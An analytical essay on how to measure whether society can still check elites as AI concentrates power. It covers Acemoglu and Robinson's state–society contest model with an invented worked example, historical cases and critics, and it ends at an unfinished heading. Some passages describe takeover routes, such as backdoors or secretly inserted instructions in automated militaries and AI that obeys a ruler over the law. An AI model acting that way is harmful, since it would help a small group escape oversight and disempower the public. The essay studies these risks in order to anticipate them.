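# Measuring the balance of power between elites and society as AI concentrates power

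## The question and the terms it uses

AI-enabled power concentration is a shift of power to one person or a small group through their control of advanced artificial intelligence. Under one proposed test, it becomes dangerous when the rest of society is no longer strong enough to check the people at the top. There is no accepted way to measure that strength yet.

A president who loses an election and decides to stay in office needs soldiers to hold the capital, officials to carry out his decrees, and taxpayers to pay for both. Any of these people can refuse. Soldiers can stay in barracks, officials can stall, and workers can cut tax revenue by striking. If AI systems fly the drones, run the ministries and sort through intercepted messages, and a few heavily automated companies pay most of the tax, the president needs far fewer people and can pick them for loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence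 Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which AI aligned with a dictator's commands performs the key functions of the state.

A small force can seize power when everyone else with a gun stands aside. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both cases appear in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Others may stand aside because they fear bloodshed or because they don't know what is happening until it is over. A usurper therefore needs a few people to act and many more to go along. AI might reduce the number he needs to act, and it might also make it harder for the rest to organise against him.

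### Two drivers

Accounts of how AI could concentrate power usually name two causes. The first is the automation of labour. Large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. As 80,000 Hours points out, whoever leads such an undertaking has to persuade those people that it is good, or at least tolerable, and an AI workforce would remove that need. Automation would also shift income. Roughly half of world GDP, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and more of it would go to the owners of capital as machines take over tasks. Even a cynical government now has a reason to look after its population, because healthy and contented people pay more tax and rebel less. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason.

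How far this will go is very uncertain. The profile cites a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their aggregate forecast was 2047 for the year when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave even odds of full automation of labour by 2116. The two questions sound nearly alike, so the gap of about seventy years between the answers is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Automation could also raise wages for a while, if the tasks that only humans can do become the bottleneck for everything else.

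The other driver is a runaway lead in AI research. A developer whose AI can do AI research can use it to build better AI, which speeds up the research further. Rivals may start the same feedback loop within months, but they may not catch up if they begin far enough behind or if the leader's first jump is large enough. At the extreme, one country or company could become much richer than the rest of the world combined, but according to 80,000 Hours, it would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up gains from trade, and stop its technology from leaking out. The feedback loop might also lose momentum. The median respondent in the survey put only a 20% chance on explosive progress two years after machines reach human level.

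Automation reduces what a ruler loses when people refuse to cooperate. This can happen even if a dozen companies sell equally good AI. A research lead instead makes whoever holds it stronger against everyone, including other powerful people.

According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and the people, AI's most obvious influence today is in selecting what passes for fact and shaping how people interpret it. A UK government study found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers and other skilled persuaders. This does not show whether AI could replace an army or a civil service. Very few firms control the hardware that AI runs on. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and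 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Power and its four sources

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this for AI, defining an actor's power as the extent to which it can bring about the results it wants, even when others resist. Their wording is more convenient here because it fits a company or a ministry as easily as a person.

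Theorists have long disagreed over whether power is fundamentally power over other people or power to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) attributes the first view to Weber and to the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt take the second view. Arendt defines power as the human ability to act in concert. The distinction matters for AI because one kind of power can grow while the other shrinks. If AI doubles a country's output, its people can together do more than before, while most of them may have less say over what happens. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann calls the power people share collective power and the power some hold over others distributive power. He notes that most real relationships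 contain both. For example, workers and employers fight over pay, but they also need each other to earn a living.

*The Grammar of Social Power* defines an agent's social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others. This definition closely fits the president's case. AI could replace the people who assist the president and weaken the resistance of others.

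In his later work, Steven Lukes held that power is a potential that its holder may never use. If he is right, a year without strikes or crackdowns is poor evidence about whether elites or society is stronger, since society may be content or may have given up. Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something people own in larger or smaller amounts, and thought of it as a relation that exists only in action. Her objection is a problem for comparing the two sides, because counting the computer chips on one side and the union members on the other doesn't show who would win a conflict.

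Still, a measure has to start from something observable, and Mann's account of power is a useful place to look. He distinguishes four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Each is a network of organisations through which people pursue their goals.

- **Ideological power** grows out of the human need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Organised religion is its usual form. An AI example would be an adviser that millions of people consult every day and that leans slightly towards the interests of the company that trained it.
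- **Economic power** comes from organising how people extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. A firm that owns the data centres on which other businesses and the government depend could use them to dictate terms.
- **Military power** is organised physical violence. Here the example is a drone force whose AI obeys the head of state personally, whatever the law requires.
- **Political power** is the regulation of a territory by a state. A tax office or police service run by AI would have no clerk who could refuse an unlawful order.

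In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, G. William Domhoff explains why Mann separates military from political power when most theorists merge them. Many historical states did not control all the armed forces on their territory, and even an army under official state control is usually separate enough for its leaders to overthrow the government. AI may widen the gap between military and political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, instructions secretly inserted by insiders, and cyber-attacks among the ways someone could take over an automated military. An engineer at a supplier, who commands no soldiers today, might be able to do this.

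Holders of one kind of power can also turn it into another, as when money buys political influence or an army installs a government. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, which has no single primary form. A measure that tracks only wealth, or only control of the armed forces, could therefore miss growth in another kind of power until its holders convert it into the kind being measured.

### Elite and society

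An elite is the small group that controls the state, a leading AI company or another powerful organisation. Society is everyone outside that elite, whether they act alone or through unions, associations, parties, the press and protest. Both terms are relative. The chief executive of an AI company belongs to the elite in relation to the company's customers and employees, but in relation to a head of state with an automated army, she is part of society and one more person who might resist.

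The two can also merge. 80,000 Hours sketches a fictional United States in which the government pools all AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. One company holds three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers that the whole council relies on. Within a few years, the company's systems draft most of the proposals and its other models evaluate them. It would be unclear whether the government or the company rules that country. The two can also come into conflict, as in the recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs describe as a warning shot. The distinction between elites matters because a remedy against one can strengthen another. More government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so.

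An elite can also concentrate power without abolishing elections. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a society where people vote for whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. The voters don't mind much, because they are getting rich. A measure based only on whether elections take place would give this society a good score.

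Below the elite there is often a ruling coalition, made up of the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials whom a head of state needs and who could remove him. Boards and senior executives play the same role for company leaders. If loyal AI systems can carry out the leader's orders directly, coalition members lose their power over him and in effect become part of society.

Society has sometimes been stronger than its elites. Domhoff reports the idea that some prehistoric groups had inverted power structures, in which ordinary members restrained would-be rulers with gossip, scorn, shunning and, if necessary, assassination. People could also walk away, leaving an ambitious leader without followers. Restraining leaders in these ways is much harder in large societies. Domhoff notes that for most of Western history the classes without property found it very difficult to organise, while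 the dominant classes were often well organised.

Those cases suggest that societal strength, meaning society's ability to make an elite stop or change course, depends on two things. The first is capacity to organise, or whether people can act together even though each would rather let somebody else take the risk. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who model the contest between elites and society, call this societal capacity. The second is elite dependence, or how much the elite loses when people withhold work, taxes, military service or obedience. A population that lacks either one may have little leverage, even if it has the other. A balance of power exists when neither the elite nor society can reliably impose its will on the other, even if one is stronger.

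### Two definitions and what they leave unmeasured

Not every gain by an elite is a catastrophe, so writers on the subject have tried to define the extreme case. 80,000 Hours defines it as a world in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would not meet this definition, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions, but such a coup could be a large step towards that world.

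Stead and Hobbs's definition has three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched in a self-sustaining order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The last condition is central to the definition, and some would use it instead of balance as the main test of danger.

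The two definitions do not always cover the same cases. A benevolent group that made every major decision on Earth, but that others could still remove, would arguably meet only the first. A regime that severely oppressed most of its own citizens for ten years and then fell would meet neither.

Neither definition includes a way to tell when society has lost the ability to resist. 80,000 Hours argues that if all economic and military activity is automated, people will have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings will stop working. That is plausible under full automation, but it gives no guidance for a country where AI does 40% of the work and a third of the soldiering, where a warning would be useful. Stead and Hobbs give no unit or threshold for "meaningfully". They propose to assess risks using historical cases, current trends and the potential effects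 of AI, and describe their work as just beginning.

The evidence people cite tends to describe only the elite's side. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 participants, defines power centralisation partly by the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. One comment in the study treats the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 as fairly conclusive evidence of centralisation. That share shows how large the biggest firms have become relative to the rest of the index, but not whether a court, a strike or an election could still stop one of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

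Three questions follow:

1. Is a balance between elite and society the right test of dangerous concentration, or would some other criterion, such as whether people can still reverse a hold on power, pick out the danger better?
2. How could anyone measure the strength of each side, given that power is partly a potential that nobody sees until someone uses it?
3. How much societal strength is enough? The answer presumably depends on whom society has to stop and how quickly, since a coup may leave days to respond and a slow loss of economic leverage may leave years.

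## A model of the contest between elites and society

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) built a formal model of how elites and society gain and lose strength by competing with each other. The model does not include AI. They wanted to know why tax revenue is close to half of national income in western and northern Europe but less than a tenth in many sub-Saharan African countries. They argue that an elite builds the strongest state when society is strong enough to fight back. In their model, a strong society restrains the elite and also gives it a reason to keep building the state.

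Their 2019 book on liberty, *The Narrow Corridor*, uses the same idea. In MIT News's summary, people need a state to protect them from domination by others in society, but the state can itself become an instrument of violence. Liberal democracies therefore sit in a corridor between lawlessness and authoritarianism. Inside it, state and society push each other to grow, which the book calls the Red Queen effect.

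### How the contest works

The model has two players, the elite and society. The elite is whoever controls the state, and its strength is state capacity, *s*. Society's strength is its capacity to organise, *x*. Both variables range from 0 to 1. Each kind of strength is useful in peacetime as well as in conflict. For example, taxes can pay for roads or riot police, and a well-organised town can run an irrigation system or a general strike.

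At each moment both sides choose how much to invest in their own capacity. Capacity wears out at a constant rate, δ, so a side that invests nothing gets weaker. Investment has a cost, which is higher for a side whose capacity is below a threshold, γ, and rises the further below it the side is. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this extra cost with Britain's excise tax, which needed trained, paid and supervised officers stationed all over the country before it worked well. Once they were in place, expanding the system was cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the same holds for society, where the first national associations are the hardest to build.

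The two sides then fight over the economy's income, and the winner takes all of it. The fight can be an election, a strike, a protest or a war. The elite wins if *s* is at least as large as *x* plus a random term for luck. Its probability of winning is therefore H(*s* − *x*), where H is the cumulative distribution of luck. If the two capacities are equal, each side wins half the time. Only the difference between the capacities affects this probability, so adding 0.2 to both does not change it.

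In the simplest version, each side looks only at the present. It invests until one more unit of investment costs as much as it adds to the chance of winning. That gives two equations of motion:

dx/dt = max{ (cₓ′)⁻¹[ h(x − s) − max(γₓ − x, 0) ], 0 } − δ

ds/dt = max{ (cₛ′)⁻¹[ h(s − x) − max(γₛ − s, 0) ], 0 } − δ

In these equations, h is the density of H and measures how much a small increase in capacity raises the chance of winning. The inner "max" subtracts any surcharge. The function (c′)⁻¹, the inverse of marginal cost, turns what remains into the amount of investment worth making, which can't be negative. Subtracting δ for wear gives the rate at which capacity grows or declines.

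### Why a wide gap discourages both sides

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that h is symmetric with a single peak at zero, so extra capacity changes a side's chance of winning most when the contest is close. Suppose luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. If a side is level with its rival, adding 0.1 to its capacity raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If it is 0.9 behind, the same increase raises its chance from about 1% to about 2%.

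A side that is far ahead gains just as little from investing more, because it was going to win anyway. When society gives up, the elite relaxes, and both stop investing. Economists call this the discouragement effect, which comes from Harris and Vickers's 1980s work on races. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017), which sets out an earlier version of the model, cites a survey of contest experiments and studies of innovation as evidence for the effect. This evidence supports the general mechanism reasonably well, but laboratory subjects and firms competing for patents don't risk prison when they fall behind, as people opposing an elite can.

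Together with the surcharge, the discouragement effect produces three stable outcomes:

- **Inclusive state.** Both capacities rise to their maximum of 1.
- **Despotic state.** Society's capacity falls to 0, and state capacity settles somewhere between the threshold and 1.
- **Weak state.** State capacity falls to 0, and society's settles somewhere between the threshold and 1.

Where a country ends up depends on where it starts. Two countries that begin almost alike, but on opposite sides of a boundary, move further apart. The despotic state also ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one, because its elite has no rival to force it to keep investing.

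### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper, but they satisfy all of its assumptions. Luck is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 0.3 for both sides, and wear is 0.1. The marginal cost of investing an amount *i* is 0.12 + 2*i* for society and 0.10 + 2*i* for the elite, so the elite builds slightly more cheaply. As long as both sides are above the threshold and investing, the equations reduce to:

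dx/dt = (h − 0.12)/2 − 0.1

ds/dt = (h − 0.10)/2 − 0.1

The elite starts at *s* = 0.6. A new technology then raises *s* to its maximum of 1 in one step. The table compares two societies that face this shock, one with a capacity of 0.50 and the other with 0.35.

| | Society at 0.50 | Society at 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap before the shock | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Society's chance of winning before | 40% | 27% |
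| Gap after the shock | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Society's chance of winning after | 11% | 5% |
| Society's rate of change after | +0.068 | −0.027 |
| Elite's rate of change after | 0 (held at the ceiling) | −0.017 |
| Where they end up | x = 1, s = 1 | x = 0, s = 0.62 |

Before the shock, both societies were growing and heading for the inclusive state. Afterwards, the stronger society keeps growing and eventually catches up with the elite, which would grow too but is already at the ceiling. In the other country, both sides shrink. Society soon drops below 0.3, where the surcharge speeds up its decline, and it ends with no capacity. The elite lets its capacity fall to about 0.62, the level at which replacing what wears out is just worthwhile.

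Without the shock, the elite facing the weaker society would have ended up with a capacity of 1. The boost of 0.4 left it with a weaker state in the long run. It has little reason to object, though, because it now wins 94% of contests instead of the half it would win in the inclusive state. When income is fixed, as it is here, a selfish elite prefers despotism. It might choose differently if a strong society made the country much richer.

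### Balance as a limit on the gap

In this model, society can be weaker than the elite and still balance it. In the example, a society above the threshold does not decline as long as it is no more than about 0.60 behind the elite. Below the threshold, the permitted gap is smaller, falling to about 0.39 for a society with no capacity. The gap also depends on how much it costs society to build strength. If society's marginal cost started at 0.18 instead of 0.12, the limit would fall from 0.60 to about 0.56. A society at 0.42 facing an elite at 1 would then start to decline instead of growing, even though both sides started with the same strengths as before.

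This is a looser kind of balance than one in which neither side can reliably impose its will. Just after the shock, the society at 0.50 loses nine contests out of ten, which most people would call domination, but it is recovering. The other society loses nineteen out of twenty and is collapsing. A measure of who would win today would show two very similar countries. Telling them apart would also require knowing whether each society is still investing and how hard it is for each to organise.

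Acemoglu and Robinson do not apply the model to AI, so any such application is an inference. The simplest is to treat AI as a rise in *s*, because the state can suddenly watch, administer and police with less help. Another is to treat it as a change in how hard it is for each side to build its power. Automated surveillance could make it harder for people to organise, which would shrink the gap that society can survive, while cheap translation and drafting could make organising easier. AI might also make it easier for the elite to build capacity. In the example, that would not change the gap that society can survive, but the actual gap would widen faster.

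The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Without the shock, the elite in the weaker country would still have gone from 0.6 to 1 through ordinary investment, but by then society would have grown from 0.35 to about 0.73 and been safe. The shock is fatal to society only because it produces the same gain of 0.4 before society can respond.

I would worry most about the ceiling.

Capacities in the model cannot exceed 1. In the example, the elite's lower costs let it widen its lead by 0.01 per unit of time until it reaches this ceiling and society can catch up. Without a ceiling, the gap would keep widening until society gave up, even from a nearly equal start. A tax office may well have a natural limit, since it can't collect more than people have. It is much less clear that AI-based capacity has a limit that both sides would reach.

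### Three countries and the effect of war

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, which they consider similar enough at the start for small differences to matter.

In 1291, men from the cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore an oath to help each other and settle disputes, and they refused to accept outside judges. The oath helped solve their collective action problem because each man publicly committed himself to the common cause. People also took part directly in the cantons' assemblies. When the Habsburgs used force to support the local feudal elites, the cantons could raise a joint army, and won at Morgarten in 1315. The confederation grew, held regular meetings of delegates after 1415, and gained formal independence in 1648.

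Prussia's representative bodies, the Estates, also had considerable powers. In 1653, the Estates of Brandenburg granted Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, 530,000 thalers over six years and the right to collect the taxes himself. The nobles got a tax exemption in return. He used the revenue to start building a bureaucracy, then taxed without consent, took away the Estates' militias and had leading opponents arrested. By 1659 the Estates had retreated to local affairs.

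In Montenegro the clans were too strong for a state to form. The ruling bishop had no coercive power over them. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted and declared independence, and a member of one of them assassinated him in 1860.

War affected the three countries differently. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the Habsburg threat probably pushed the Swiss cantons to centralise just enough to enter the inclusive region. The Thirty Years War pushed Prussia out of that region into despotism, and repeated wars with the Ottomans were not enough to move Montenegro. They use this to qualify the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that war made the state, since in their model the effect of a shock depends on the balance of power when it arrives.

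This makes the theory flexible, perhaps too flexible, because it can fit any effect of war if one decides afterwards where a country stood beforehand. The paper places all three countries by historical judgement, without measuring *x* or *s*. But the theory does make predictions that could fail. If two countries have equally strong societies and undergo the same shock in favour of the state, the one with more state capacity should be more likely to become despotic. The longer a country has been despotic, the harder it should also be for it to become inclusive, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson expect China's path to an inclusive state to be very hard.

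The evidence that inclusive states end up stronger is limited. Prussian tax revenue was about 5% of national income in 1860. The Swiss central government collected only about 1.8%, but the cantons collected much more, and Acemoglu and Robinson put the total at about 10%. They had no historical figures for cantonal taxes, so they relied on modern data, in which local income taxes were over eleven times federal ones in 1965 and five times in 2018. The estimate may be right, but the comparison depends mostly on it. Prussia also put at least a quarter of its male population on its military rolls, so it might rank above Switzerland in armed force.

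### Assumptions that matter for AI

The economist Avinash Dixit admires the book's scope and historical examples, but in his review, *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (2021), he objects that "state" and "society" each need unpacking, because so much happens within and across them. He also says the book has to reckon with examples that contradict its thesis. The journal article, published the following year, doesn't cite the review and still has one elite facing one society.

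The paper's own cases show why this matters. Frederick William divided society by buying off the nobles with a tax exemption before dealing with the rest. In Switzerland the cantons, which represent society, built much of the state, although in the model only the elite builds state capacity. A similar problem would arise with AI if a government and an AI company were rivals, because either might side with the public against the other. A model with two players cannot represent such alliances, or a company whose strength lies outside the state.

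The model also treats society as a single player that weighs the trade-offs and invests on everyone's behalf. This assumes away much of the difficulty of getting people to act collectively. Real societies will probably invest less than the model predicts, so the power gap they can survive is probably narrower.

The winner-takes-all rule makes both sides invest more. If each side instead kept a tenth of national income whatever happened, they would fight over only the remaining four-fifths. Both would then invest less, and the limit in the worked example would fall from about 0.60 to about 0.54. A constitution that protects the loser could therefore make society less vigilant. But it would also make losing less terrible, and the model leaves out what a desperate loser might do.

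Patience changes the results more than any of this. In the second half of the paper, the players care about both present and future contests. If they are impatient enough, the same three outcomes remain. If they are patient enough, only the inclusive state remains, and every country reaches it from any starting point. At intermediate levels, one of the two lopsided outcomes may disappear while the other remains. Acemoglu and Robinson find impatience plausible, since ruling families die out and states get conquered. Despotism in the model therefore depends on impatience, because a winner takes the income at stake but can't prevent later contests. This makes the model an odd fit for an elite that uses AI to entrench itself permanently.

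The basic model also leaves out the elite's dependence on other people's labour. It fixes income at 1, so the economy produces just as much when society has no capacity as when it is fully organised. A more general version lets income depend on the capacities of both sides, which gives the elite some reason to want an organised society, but even in that version people can't win just by refusing to work. Societal strength rests on both the capacity to organise and the elite's need for labour. The model explains only the first, and automation may do more damage to the second.

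### Other critics and the empirical record

McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, praises the scholarship in *The Narrow Corridor* but finds its theory mechanical. She thinks it confuses necessary with sufficient conditions and plays down ideas. The journal article does give ideas some role, drawing on Elisabeth Wood's study of the civil war in El Salvador, where people joined the insurgency out of moral commitment and defiance. But it treats ideas only as a source of capacity to organise, and McCloskey wants them to have a much larger role. A reviewer for the Independent Institute argues that the book too easily equates having no state with having no law, and that stateless societies can be peaceful and prosperous. If so, the weak-state side of the corridor is less dangerous than the book suggests, though the danger from a dominant elite is unchanged.

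Murphy and O'Reilly (2023), in *The Expansive Corridor*, tested the theory on historical data and found very little support for it. They used expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project. They measured society's strength by participation in civil society, and the state's strength by combining ratings of the rule of law, control of territory, impartial administration and the provision of public goods. A balance between the two mostly did not predict improvement in both.

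Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023), in *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, partly replicated this test with 48 countries from 1855 to 2015. They divided the corridor into parts and counted how often countries moved between them from one decade to the next. Most countries improved on both measures, whether they began inside or outside the corridor. Society also grew stronger in countries with unusually strong states, such as Japan and Austria, although the model predicts that it would weaken there. The chance per decade of moving to the corridor's stronger parts was about 10% for countries that were in the corridor but weak on both measures, and 16% for countries where the state outweighed society.

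These figures count against the claim that despotism is a trap, but the same table gives more support to the claim that the inclusive state is stable. Hanioğlu and Yücel split the strong part of the corridor by whether state or society scored higher. Their figures add up to a 98% chance that a country where the state scored higher would still be in the strong part a decade later, and an 89% chance for a country where society scored higher.

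Neither result is decisive. Hanioğlu and Yücel drew the corridor's boundaries in advance, and they concede that the corridor is very wide. Both measures are standardised, so a country with equal scores is equally far from the average on each, which is little evidence of who would win a conflict. State capacity and participation also rose across much of the world over those 160 years, for reasons that may be unrelated to competition between them. The sample includes only countries with data going back far enough, so it probably leaves out many places where no state ever formed. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses language models to score twelve countries on both axes, but a fair test would still need a boundary based on what each side can do to the other.

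## Is balance the right test of dangerous concentration?

The case for using balance as a test rests on three premises:

1. Concentrated power is dangerous when nobody can make its holders stop.
2. Whether anyone can make them stop depends on how strong society is relative to them.
3. Observers can estimate that relative strength before a showdown.

If all three are true, observers can compare the two sides and raise the alarm when society falls too far behind.

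Balance limits both sides, but the premises of this argument concern only what an elite can impose on society. They give no reason for alarm if society wins every time. At best, they show that society needs some minimum strength. The difference between minimum strength and balance matters most in countries where the state barely functions.

### Power that nobody can stop

Power can do great harm even when others could eventually take it away. A president can start a war years before voters get a chance to remove him. The first premise therefore needs a time limit. Power is dangerous when nobody can stop its holders before they do serious damage.

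An unstoppable ruler might govern well for forty years, but he could also change his mind or leave power to someone worse, and his subjects would have no remedy. 80,000 Hours argues from history that unchecked power can lead to tyranny and atrocities, and expects rulers with an AI advantage to use it to secure their regimes. Because danger means a risk of harm, the premise seems sound once it has a time limit.

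### When elites check each other

Some of the worst regimes fell to other elites. In her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar points out that rival states conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost out to competitors who ran things differently. She also thinks that narrower groups, such as journalists and the US Supreme Court, are probably more important checks than the public as a whole. If she is right, a country with a weak public could be safe if its elites were evenly matched.

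One reply is that a rival company or a hostile court counts as part of society when it resists. This defends the premise but risks making it empty, because "society" could then mean whoever stops the elite. It is better to estimate the strength of the public and of rival elites separately, because they can fail to stop an elite for different reasons.

Rival elites can make a deal. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might one day enforce agreements permanently, so that a few powers could divide the world's resources among themselves, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible. Even without a deal, rivals look after their own interests. Two AI companies might each stop the other from taking over a market while both ignore their customers.

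Elites who resist usually also need other people behind them. A court that rules against a president has no soldiers, so it relies on officials to obey the ruling. According to a 2026 map of power concentration research, posted on the forum LessWrong, democracies prevent coups mainly through the government's legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. All of these depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate, so loyal AI systems would weaken them too.

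The public also needs allies among the elite. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin argues that the masses don't make revolutions by themselves, and that discontent becomes effective when breakaway members of the elite, whom he calls counter-elites, organise it. He expects AI to threaten the jobs of workers with advanced degrees, who tend to have the skills and connections to organise. AI could therefore give an opposition leaders while making their followers' strikes less effective.

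### Strong associations in a weak republic

A well-organised society can also help a would-be autocrat. In *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, Berman (1997) used Germany's interwar democracy to challenge the view that a vigorous civil society strengthens democratic government, which she associates with the political scientist Robert Putnam. Germans joined a great many clubs, but the national parties were weak, and most served one social group. Socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants even had separate choirs and bird-watching clubs, which deepened the divisions between them.

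The Nazis took over many of these organisations from the inside. The Reichslandbund, a farmers' league, had 5.6 million members by the end of the 1920s. Walther Darré, who ran the party's agricultural organisation, first placed supporters in the league's lower ranks and then got a Nazi appointed as one of its four presidents. In 1932 the league endorsed the party. Berman concludes that associations are a "politically neutral multiplier", whose effects depend on the political context.

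Her argument rested on one country's history. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) tested it in *Bowling for Fascism* by comparing 229 German towns and cities. People joined the Nazi Party at least 15% faster where the number of associations per person was one standard deviation higher. Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined in places with above-median association density, compared with 28 elsewhere.

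The link between clubs and Nazi party entry might exist because towns that already leaned towards the Nazis had more clubs. To address this possibility, Satyanath and colleagues used the density of clubs in the 1860s to predict density in the 1920s, and again found a strong link with party entry. The older clubs owed much to the democratic revolution of 1848, whose supporters did not share the Nazis' racism or militarism. This makes a causal effect more plausible, although the method assumes that the older clubs influenced Nazi recruitment only through their effect on later clubs.

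In German states with more stable governments, a higher density of associations did not predict faster entry into the Nazi Party, which supports Berman's claim about political context. Berman's later restatement, *Revisiting “Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic”* (2021), puts more weight on whether associations bring different groups together. The town data fit this less well, because clubs that bridged social divides predicted Nazi recruitment just as clubs for a single group did.

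Before 1933, the Nazis were outside the elite that controlled the German state, so a simple count of organisations and members would have shown their growth as a gain for society until they became the elite. But organisation also helped some people resist them. Workers and Catholics were less likely to vote Nazi, which Berman attributes largely to the close ties between their parties and their associations.

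The relevant strength is therefore what people would actually use against a particular elite or would-be elite. AI tools for coordination raise the same problem. As Hadshar told Qureshi, a tool that helps the public coordinate could also help people plan a coup.

### Estimating strength before a showdown

This revision makes the third premise harder to defend, because allegiances are harder to observe than memberships. Political scientists often model coups as coordination games, in which each soldier's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. A convincing broadcast might therefore lead an army to join a coup it would otherwise have crushed, even though its troop count is the same in both cases.

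But people with a lot at stake make such estimates anyway. In 1932 the German army held a war game to find out what would happen in a civil war. According to Satyanath and colleagues, it suggested that the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force, had a good chance of defeating the regular armed forces, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men. The head of the army decided that he could not suppress the party by force, and in December he sought a compromise with its moderates. This was an early step towards bringing the Nazis into government.

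The estimate affected what happened even though the two forces never fought. An elite may give way if it expects to lose and act if it expects to win, so beliefs about relative strength are part of the evidence.

The army's estimate may have missed how fragile the Nazis were, because the war game compared two forces in battle and could not test how long either would hold together outside it. Berman notes that the Nazis were in trouble after the July 1932 election, with dissent in their coalition and difficulty keeping up enthusiasm and funding. A few more months out of power might have started to break the party up.

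Any estimate of relative strength should therefore be a range and specify the date and the kind of conflict. Some parts of the estimate are easier to establish than others; for example, observers can find out whether a drone fleet needs human crews long before they can tell whether those crews would mutiny. A rough estimate may be enough to justify a warning, but using one to declare a country safe would be reckless.

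### Three rival criteria

**How few people decide** is one possible test, and it comes close to what many people fear about AI. 80,000 Hours describes the harm as most people having no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives. In principle, one could count the people who do have a say. But a small number isn't always alarming. Many democracies let a handful of central bankers set interest rates, and could change the law if they objected. The official decision-makers may also not be the real ones, as in Hadshar's scenario where elections continue but oligarchs settle the important questions.

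A few people may come to decide everything because society is too weak to force them to share power. But a strong society may also be content to leave decisions to a few. The number of decision-makers and the balance of power are therefore each only weak evidence about the other.

By the test of **contestability and reversibility**, concentration is dangerous when others can no longer challenge and undo it. Stead and Hobbs build this test into their definition of extreme concentration and list five ways power could become entrenched. In three of them, the ruling coalition, ordinary people, or rival countries and companies lose their leverage to push back.

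The other two could happen without a dominant elite. Values embedded in AI systems might persist after the people who chose them have died, and a society might depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm. Even a very strong society could get stuck in either of these ways.

Balance is thus one of several causes of contestability. It matters most when someone breaks the rules, as when a president refuses to leave office after losing an election. Reversibility also depends partly on consequences, because people might overthrow a ruler and still be unable to undo what he did.

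**Freedom from domination.** Political philosophers in the republican tradition, which includes Machiavelli, think that people are unfree whenever someone else has unaccountable power over them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies this idea to AI using Philip Pettit's definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever he likes and with impunity. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment.

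Interference can also occur without domination. Locking up an alcoholic's drink at his own request limits what he can do but protects a choice he wants to make. Pettit calls the remedy for domination "antipower", meaning reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern one's life.

Hamilton cites the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer for the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, the kind master is a problem only to the extent that he might stop being kind. The disagreement matters less than it seems for judging danger, because people would usually have reason to worry about both the power of an elite with unchecked AI and how the elite might use it.

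Antipower is the closest of these ideas to balance. A public that can make its rulers stop has collective antipower over them, but this doesn't protect every member of the public. A majority strong enough to restrain the government might use the same strength against a minority. And even in a country where power is balanced between elites and society, many people can live in fear of a husband or an employer.

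Balance can't replace any of the three criteria, but it is useful because it may change before they do. Courts can keep hearing cases, and thousands of people can keep sharing in decisions, after the elite has stopped needing anyone's cooperation.

### Five hard cases

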